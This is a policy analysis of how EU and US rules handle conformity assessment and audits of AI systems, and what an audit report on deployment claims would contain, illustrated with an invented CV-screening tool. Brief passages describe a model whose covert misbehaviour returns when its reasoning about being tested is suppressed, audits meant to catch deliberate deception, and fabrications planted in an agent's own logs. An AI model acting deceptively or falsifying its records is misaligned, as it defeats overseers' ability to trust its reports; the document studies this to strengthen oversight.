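Authorities can challenge a conformity assessment later. National market surveillance authorities can obtain the documentation and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The European Union's amending regulation allows the office to order companies to explain their systems and give access to them, and to appoint independent external auditors. These are enforcement powers, and authorities may never use them on most systems.

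The Commission could also bring in outside assessors earlier. Article 43 lets it extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III areas, taking into account how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The 2026 amendments kept this power. The Commission could therefore require outside assessment of hiring tools without a new law, but the assessment would produce a certificate of compliance, not necessarily a finding on each deployment claim.

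### What a notified body can demand, test and certify

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality-management system and examines the technical documentation. It can get full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If other reasonable means have failed, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters.

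The chatbot scored 920 out of 1,000, but a notified body could reject the exam as unrepresentative and require a test on real patients' messages. Apollo Research, by contrast, had three days with Astra and no published right to more time.

The notified body issues a certificate if the documentation satisfies it. The certificate gives the body's conclusions and any conditions on the certificate's validity. If the body refuses, it must give detailed reasons, and if the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits the quality-management system and may test the AI system again.

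Biometric systems, including those for remote identification, sorting people into categories by biometric data, and emotion recognition, are the only Annex III systems that a notified body can currently assess. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission issues as a substitute, may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

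Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The European Union's amending regulation rewrote this part of Article 43, and assessment now has to include the provider's quality-management system for AI. The notified body's powers to examine, test and follow up also apply. Where a product law allows self-assessment, as the toy rules do, the manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. A chatbot that is both a medical device and an Annex III system, such as one that sorts emergency patients by urgency, goes through the medical-device procedure.

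The amendments also changed who may assess AI systems. Notified bodies that already work under product laws can do so for now if authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new Annex XIV sorts designations by product and by type of technology, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as agents. If a model's developer sells a biometric system built on its own model, the AI Office is formally responsible for any third-party assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which the developer pays directly.

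A certificate under Annex VII is the closest thing in the Act to the proposed audit report. To judge whether the chatbot is accurate enough for its intended purpose, the assessor has to consider that purpose, which the brochure helps to define. A thorough assessor would probably ask many of the same questions as an auditor of deployment claims. But the assessor has to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It needn't go through the provider's claims one by one, mark which ones the tests support, or publish a narrower claim that the tests would support instead.

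### The declaration, the database and who sees what

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark to the system. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, states that the system complies, and lists any harmonised standards and any notified body involved, but it contains no test results. The provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years.

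Providers of most Annex III systems then register them in a public EU database. The entry includes the intended purpose, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use, so accuracy figures for hiring tools and credit-scoring systems should become public. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Annex I products don't have to appear in this database unless they are also Annex III systems.

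| Document | What it contains about tests | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Test logs, signed reports, expected accuracy, reasons for the metrics | The provider, a notified body if one takes part, and authorities |
| Instructions for use | Declared accuracy, metrics and known limits | Deployers, and the public for most Annex III systems |
| Notified body's reasoned decision | Conclusions on the documentation, with reasons | The provider, and authorities on request |
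| Certificate | Conclusions and any conditions | The provider and authorities, and the public if it is in an open database entry |
| Declaration of conformity | No results | Authorities, and the public for most Annex III systems |

A provider may conclude that a system in an Annex III area isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but it must still register the system. The Act originally required the registration to include a short summary of the provider's grounds. The 2026 amendments removed that requirement to simplify registration. The provider must document its assessment, and authorities can ask for it, but the public will see only which legal exception the provider relied on.

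### One standard so far

Harmonised standards could settle much of what the Act leaves to providers, such as how to choose test data or how much statistical confidence is enough. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, the step that triggers the presumption of compliance.

The Commission has cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality-management system, meaning its organised procedures for tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, announced the publication of the standard in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October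 2026. Following the standard therefore gives a presumption of compliance for quality management but not for accuracy, and a company with excellent procedures can still test its chatbot on the wrong questions.

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were still developing the other standards. Two drafts came out in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers the events that a system should log, including signs of a possible substantial modification, and has clauses on technical documentation and instructions for use. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity. Outsiders have had trouble following this work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman,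 Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to make the work more transparent.

The delay in standards affects who checks the tests. If no more standards arrive before the rules apply, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body, and makers of Annex I products will lose the option of assessing themselves. Common specifications could restore the choice. The vendor of a hiring tool uses internal control whether or not standards exist, so it would have to decide for itself what adequate testing means and whether it had done it.

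## What rules and pledges for frontier models require

The high-risk rules apply to the company that sells the medical chatbot. Different rules apply to OpenAI, which supplies the underlying model. Some cover all general-purpose models. Others, mostly American, cover only "frontier models", which US state laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

None of the rules or pledges described here requires an outsider to state in writing which deployment claims a set of evaluations supports. Most require tests or a summary of tests. Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028, but that audit will check whether the developer has complied with the state's law.

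| Instrument | Status | What it requires from the developer | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Tests and a technical file | None required |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Tests, and the developer's own case for accepting the risks | Test the model, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Law | Summary of risk assessments | Optional, but the developer must report their involvement |
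| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Summary of risk assessments | Optional, but the developer must report their involvement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Summary of risk assessments | Annual compliance check |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | No new report | Auditors must register |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and standards | An external auditor, with an unclear task |

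### The AI Act's duties on models

The AI Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file covering its tests of the model and their results. The AI Office and national authorities can request the file, but the public can't. Developers of open-source models don't have to keep one unless the model poses a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU.

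The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, so a developer can apparently comply with Article 55 without an outside tester.

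### What the chatbot company can get from OpenAI

Article 53 also requires OpenAI to give information to companies that intend to build its model into their own systems. The information must be enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act. Material behind a model's system card can reach the technical file of a high-risk product in this way.

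The minimum contents set out in Annex XII include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be part of, the acceptable-use policy, the formats of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data, but not evaluation results.

Suppose the chatbot company wants to cite Astra's 64.7 on HealthBench Professional alongside its own tests. The chatbot may run at a lower reasoning effort to save money, so the company needs to know which setting produced the score, and OpenAI's health section omits this. The company could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without this detail, but Article 53 also protects OpenAI's trade secrets, and the Act doesn't specify how to balance the two. A company with enough bargaining power may do better to negotiate for the detail in the written agreement with suppliers that Article 25 requires.

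Even with OpenAI's complete test records, the company would still have to test its own chatbot, which has its own instructions and safeguards.

### The Code of Practice: a reasoned case, made by the developer

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way for developers to comply with Articles 53 and 55. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

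A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report covers the signatory's evaluations and must justify the decision that the remaining risks are acceptable. It must also state the safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In Toulmin's terms, the Code requires a claim, support for it and possible rebuttals. A good Model Report should therefore state what result would have put the model at a given risk level, which is what Mowshowitz wanted to know about Mythos 5.2 and CB-2. The public may learn much less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

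The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. The other is for a signatory that searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. That signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

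An exception for similar models makes sense for minor updates, but it depends on the developer's own comparison. Anthropic's finding on Opus 5.5, for example, relied on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, a model the company had been unsure about. After a series of such comparisons, a developer's newest model could differ greatly from the last one that outsiders tested.

When outside evaluators do take part, their task under the Code is to test the model, not to judge whether the developer's justification follows from the evidence as a whole. The AI Office can examine that question, but it doesn't have to publish its answer.

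### Summaries in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of those risks, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could presumably meet that last requirement by reporting that none were involved. A system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with similar duties under the AI Act, which require developers to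 report to regulators.

SB 53 also requires the transparency report to list the model's intended uses, but it doesn't require evidence that the model is fit for them. A developer could list medical advice without reporting any health test, since the only results it has to summarise concern catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. Bad medical advice wouldn't count, however many patients it harmed.

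SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore make a claim that its tests don't adequately support and still comply with the law.

New York's law is nearly the same. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. One difference in wording is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, which could give its regulator grounds to object to a vague framework.

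Lawmakers in New York and California considered requiring outside review but dropped the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original RAISE bill would have made large developers hire auditors to verify their compliance. In California, a state working group had recommended third-party audits, and a 2025 analysis by a State Assembly committee describes amendments to SB 53 that would have required third-party assessments.

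The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure as a first step, arguing that detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. This is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of a statute, but a weaker one for leaving out an audit requirement, because auditors can update their methods without waiting for lawmakers.

### The Illinois audit

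Illinois adopted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law's audit has "no analog in California or New York law". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a broader shift away from relying on developers' own accounts.

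Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains most of California's requirements and adds an audit. From 1 January 2028, a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

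The auditor then writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the relevant section of the Act
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including who is responsible for them
- the auditors' methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if they ask for access to the report, the developer may make the redactions the law permits, so the state might not see everything the auditor wrote. Latham & Watkins puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

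An auditor of OpenAI would check whether the company has a framework, applies it and publishes the required summaries. The law lets developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI's framework set a threshold of 0.60 on the SHP2 protein test and Astra scored 0.40, the auditor could confirm that OpenAI had applied the threshold correctly. The law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to assess whether 0.60 was the right threshold, or whether predicting the behaviour of one protein is a reasonable stand-in for designing a pathogen.

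The audit could still lead to some judgments about claims, because it covers the whole section of the Act, including a ban, like California's, on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checked compliance with that ban would have to compare a developer's public statements with its unpublished evidence. If a system card stated that a model couldn't meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, but internal tests suggested that it could, the auditor could report a material deviation. That would be a finding on a claim about release, though only on catastrophic risk and subject to the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Nobody has carried out such an audit yet, so it isn't clear how many auditors would read their task this way.

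The audit is also of limited value to anyone deciding whether to use a new model, because it covers the developer once a year and isn't tied to a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Under an annual audit, customers could use both for months before an auditor examined how OpenAI had assessed either one.

### Rules for auditors in California

California has started to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first bill gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations". These are bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of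 AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting a "covered AI audit" from that date.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a framework for outside assessments of AI systems' potential safety risks. But according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 had a broader definition, which a California State Assembly committee's analysis says also included assessing an AI system or model against an "advanced safety standard". If the final definition is as narrow as Xinhua's summary suggests, a registered auditor could do its whole job without assessing what a model's test results show.

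The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that Virginia legislators ordered a study of how to license AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027.

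The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' financial records, but the comparison only partly fits Illinois. An accountant judges a company's claims by giving an opinion on whether its published accounts are fair. Illinois mainly requires auditors to check whether a developer has followed the required procedures.

### The White House accord

At federal level, six companies have made voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

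The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

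There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan points out. None of the five published commitments requires a company to release its auditor's report, or specifies whether the auditor will examine individual models, the company's controls or both. Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January for the standards it will use to judge the company. The standards are described only as "internal", so each company may be free to write its own. In that case, an auditor could find that a company had met every standard without considering whether the standards were adequate.

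The published commitments wouldn't prevent a developer from going further, for example by asking its auditor to examine the claims in its next system card and publish the findings.

The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the details could also affect Illinois, which will let developers follow a designated federal rule instead of its own Act only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The Illinois provision describes these as audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and its incident reporting. A federal rule that used the same words could lead auditors to examine the assessments themselves, at least for catastrophic risks, but the clinic would still have no independent finding on whether the chatbot is safe for its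 patients.

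## What an audit report on deployment claims would contain

No law prescribes the contents of an audit report on deployment claims, but researchers have described most of the parts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists a scope, a level of assurance, conclusions, the reasoning behind them, recommendations and supporting documentation. Staufer and colleagues drew on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts to design an "audit card" with six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process (mainly how the auditors were chosen and who paid them), and who reviewed the result. Auditors should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

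Neither list specifies which claims the auditors should judge. An employer or clinic needs a verdict on each claim it plans to rely on.

### An invented example: software that screens CVs

In an invented example, a vendor sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. Under the AI Act, the vendor would assess its own tool, so an audit report could be the only outside check on the evidence before the sale. The vendor claims in its brochure that the tool "decides as your recruiters would", that it does so for older applicants too, and that it is fair to applicants of every age.

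To test the tool, the vendor ran it on 1,000 past applications for store jobs at a retailer in Ireland. Its recommendations matched the recruiters' decisions on 920 of them, including 50 of the 60 from applicants over 55. The vendor had set a minimum of 85% agreement beforehand.

### Stating the claim exactly

A claim that a system "decides as your recruiters would" is too vague to check. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, want a claim to name what is being assessed, the conditions and an acceptance criterion. One of their examples is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when images contain a stated amount of noise. A classifier that meets this requirement might still fail in fog, which the claim doesn't cover.

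*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires the reviewer to settle four things before reaching a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the decision rule. In the paper's example, an invented firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The rewritten claim covers only emails with attachments sent in March 2026 under version 3 of one policy. A reader who saw only the verdict could easily miss how much narrower this is than the firm's statement. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends quoting the original claim word for word and printing the version the audit supports beside it.

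For the CV tool, the first claim might become "Version 4.1, at its default settings, agrees with this retailer's recruiters on at least 85% of applications for store jobs." The reviewer also needs a decision rule, which Article 9 of the AI Act does not specify. The reviewer could call a claim supported if the whole 95% interval lies above 85%, contradicted if the whole interval lies below it, and undecided otherwise. If the reviewer considered only the score, the result for applicants over 55 (83.3%) would fail, but one more agreement would raise it to exactly 85% and it would pass.

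### The version tested and the records behind the result

The reviewer then identifies the system by its software version, its underlying model, the vendor's instructions to the model, and the cut-off score for recommending an interview. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "configuration drift", in which the same model behaves differently after a developer changes its instructions, filters or access to tools. If the vendor tested the tool with one cut-off and sells it with another, the 920 agreements do not measure the performance of the product on sale.

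The report should also list each piece of evidence and who produced it. At the invented firm in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent's own log shows three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The valid signature on the agent's log protects the entries in it but can't reveal that one was never written. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. A tamper check on the log that the agent's software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

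The vendor of the CV tool could leave out applications too. Suppose the retailer had received 1,060 applications and the vendor had dropped 60 on which the tool disagreed with the recruiters. The full result would be 920 out of 1,060, with an interval from about 84.6% to 88.7%, and the first claim would be undecided. The reviewer can rule this out by getting the list of applications from the retailer instead of the vendor.

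### From the results to the findings

With all 1,000 applications accounted for, the tool's agreement rate is 92%, with a 95% interval from about 90% to 94%, which supports the first claim for this population. Applying the result to future hiring assumes that applicants and recruiters will resemble those in the test, which is reasonable for the same retailer next year but doubtful for a hospital hiring surgeons. A test at one retailer can't support the brochure's promise of agreement with "your" recruiters, whoever the buyer is.

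The agreement rate also depends on the mix of applicants' ages. The tool agreed with recruiters on 870 of the 940 applicants aged 55 or under, or 92.6%. If half the applicants were over 55, the expected agreement would fall to about 88%, with a range of roughly 83% to 93%. The first claim would then be undecided under the reviewer's rule.

For applicants over 55, the interval runs from about 72% to 91%, so the true rate could be above or below 85% and the second claim is undecided. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, separates two reasons for an inconclusive result: an incomplete audit and statistical uncertainty. A reader needs to know which one applies because the remedies differ. Here the reason is statistical uncertainty, and more applications would help. If the tool agreed on 180 of 200, the interval would start just above 85%.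 If its rate stayed at 83.3%, the reviewer would need about 1,800 applications to show that it falls short of 85%.

At the invented firm, auditors can't determine whether one email was approved, even with a larger sample, because the log that should have recorded its approval was lost in a storage migration. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping finding, not as a violation, since someone may have approved the email.

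The firm's claim is also much easier to disprove than the vendor's. It covers "every" email, so one email without an approval contradicts it, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that every email was recorded. The vendor claimed only a rate, and 80 disagreements are compatible with that rate.

The third claim, that the tool is fair, is unsupported, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't change that, because agreement with recruiters doesn't measure fairness. If the recruiters had unfairly rejected strong older applicants, a tool that copied them would score well. Lower agreement on older applicants doesn't show that the tool is unfair either, since it might be inviting good candidates the recruiters overlooked. The vendor would have to define fairness and then test for it, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in details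 that reveal age.

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial accounts, distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, which is its quantity, from its appropriateness, which is its quality. The claim about older applicants lacks sufficient evidence, and the claim about fairness lacks appropriate evidence.

Reviewers could write similar findings about frontier models. Vishwarupe and colleagues re-examined published results from OpenAI and Apollo Research on training a model not to misbehave covertly, but didn't rerun the tests. Such misbehaviour became rarer after the training, but rose again when researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. The results support the claim that the training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, but they don't establish whether it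 does so in ordinary use.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two reviewers can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. Accountants therefore state a level of assurance, and the IAASB standard defines two. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves a higher risk, and the practitioner reports only whether they noticed anything that made them believe the information was materially wrong.

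For the CV tool, the two conclusions might read:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the tool agrees with this retailer's recruiters on at least 85% of applications for store jobs."
- Limited assurance: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the tool agrees with them on fewer than 85%."

A reviewer offering a higher level of assurance would probably rerun the tool on the retailer's files. A reviewer offering a lower level might check the vendor's spreadsheet and interview the engineer who ran the test. The 95% interval would be the same in both cases, because it accounts for chance in the sample and not for the possibility that someone altered the spreadsheet. A report therefore needs to state both the interval and the level of assurance.

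A weak claim may not qualify even for limited assurance. If the practitioner can't obtain that level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the report's users, the standard requires the practitioner to decline to give a conclusion or withdraw from the engagement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels for AI companies, based on how much the auditor can investigate and what the auditor still has to take on trust.

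| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing the system from outside and reading some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
| 2, moderate | Months, with staff interviews, internal records and reruns of some company tests | The sampled areas are representative, and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
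| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible.

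These levels describe confidence in conclusions about a whole company. The proposal favours that scope because an audit of one low-risk product can miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. This argument is strong when the concern is a catastrophe. But an employer choosing a CV tool needs evidence about that tool, and a favourable finding on the vendor as a whole wouldn't provide it.

### The reviewer's access and interests

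Readers also need to know what the reviewer could see. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, which lets an auditor send inputs and observe outputs, from "white-box" access to a model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, data and internal test results. For the CV tool, outside-the-box access may matter most, because the vendor's records could show that it had run the same comparison at five retailers and reported only the best result.

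Published evaluations rarely include all of this information. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 12 gave the auditors' expertise, but only 7 specified their access and resources. Only 3 gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people recruited for comparison with the AI rather than the auditors. The survey measured disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a report could get full marks for the item on review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it.

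A report should disclose who selected and paid the reviewer, any other business between them, and any access the vendor refused. *Frontier AI Auditing* would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and rule out payment that depends on the result. Disclosing a conflict helps an employer decide how far to trust a favourable finding, although it doesn't remove the conflict.

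### Events that would void the finding

None of the 20 surveyed reports stated when its findings would stop applying. Staufer and colleagues call such conditions "obsolescence criteria" and give three examples: substantial further training of the model, a change in the system's components, and a change in where or how people use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each certification specify the conditions it depends on and what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

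The reviewer has to choose events that could plausibly alter the verdict, such as a new model behind the CV tool, and leave out those that could not, such as a redesigned login page. Some changes would happen at the retailer, such as new hiring criteria or an older pool of applicants, and the vendor might never hear of them. The list of voiding events therefore has to go to the retailer as well.

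### The findings written out

For the invented CV tool, the reviewer's findings might read as follows:

> We examined version 4.1 at its default settings. The retailer gave us its own list of 1,000 applications for store jobs and its recruiters' decisions. We ran the tool on all of them and got the same results as the vendor. **Claim 1** is that the tool "decides as your recruiters would". We found, with reasonable assurance, that the evidence supports a narrower claim: the tool agrees with this retailer's recruiters on at least 85% of applications for store jobs. It agreed on 920 of 1,000 (95% interval: 90% to 94%). This finding does not cover other employers or other kinds of job, and it does not show that the recruiters' decisions were good. **Claim 2** is that the tool does so for older applicants too. This is undecided, because the tool agreed on 50 of 60 applications from people over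 55 and the 95% interval (72% to 91%) includes the required 85%. The vendor should test more applications from this group. **Claim 3**, that the tool is fair to applicants of every age, is unsupported. The vendor has not defined fairness, and agreement with recruiters does not measure it. The vendor should withdraw the claim or define and test it. The vendor chose us and paid a fixed fee, and we have no other business with it. We saw its internal test records but could not inspect the underlying model, which it licenses from another company. Our finding on claim 1 lapses if the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the cut-off score, if the retailer changes its hiring criteria, or if people over 55 make up more than a third of applicants.

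With this information, an employer might use the tool for store jobs, have recruiters read every application from people over 55, and ask the vendor what it means by "fair". The 92% score alone would have given the employer no reason to treat older applicants' CVs differently.

### How Common Criteria certificates compare

Computer security already has a well-established certificate that is this specific about what it covers. It is issued under Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, and more than thirty countries recognise it. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the procedure from experience as an evaluator at an accredited laboratory. The vendor writes a Security Target, a document that sets out its security claims and the parts of the product they cover. The laboratory sets up the product following the vendor's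 instructions, tests it against those claims and looks for vulnerabilities. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work.

The resulting certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration. According to the Common Criteria Users Forum page *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a certificate for version 1.0 no longer applies once the product becomes version 1.0.1, though a process called Assurance Continuity can deal with such changes. An AI audit report that followed this rule would be clear but might lapse after every small update. A report that instead listed the events that would void it could survive more updates, but the reviewer would have to predict which changes will matter.

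Common Criteria also shows why it matters who chooses the claims. An evaluation covers only what is in the Security Target, so a vendor can leave out the features that customers use most, or assign a function such as checking passwords to another system and have the laboratory assume that it works. Patel reports that buyers rarely check for this, but doesn't estimate how often vendors do it. In a draft of the standard behind Common Criteria, ISO/IEC advises purchasers to consider which properties the laboratory evaluated, and how, before deciding whether a product suits their needs.

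The vendor of the CV tool could do something similar by submitting only its first claim for audit. The report would then contain one favourable finding, while the claim "fair to applicants of every age" would stay in the brochure unaudited. To prevent this, the reviewer should start from the vendor's public claims and list any that the audit left out.

Common Criteria authorities publish the Security Target, which sets out the vendor's claims, and a Certification Report, which shows that the product passed. They do not publish the laboratory's Evaluation Technical Report, which records the evidence for each verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar division for AI companies. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

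There are good reasons to withhold material such as applicants' CVs or details that would help an attacker. But little in the findings on the CV tool is sensitive. If the published summary gave only the scope, the level of assurance and a favourable overall conclusion, an employer might never learn that the tool had been tested on just 60 people over 55.

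## The case for requiring the report, and how each workflow would change

People who want to require an audit report usually start by pointing out that a developer writing its own system card has a financial interest in good results, as does a vendor assessing its own hiring tool. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes a comment from IEEE, an association of engineers, that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest".

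NTIA saw value in self-assessment because insiders have the best access to a system and, in 2024, had more mature methods than outsiders. Two industry associations told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. NTIA still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since companies may be more forgiving of their own systems than outsiders would be.

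*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes AI companies as currently "grading their own homework". Its argument applies even to companies acting in good faith, because a close-knit team can talk itself out of doubts and may not foresee how strangers will use its product. The proposal also cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about self-certification under commercial pressure. That comparison supports independent review in general, but it doesn't show that reviewers should issue a written finding on each claim.

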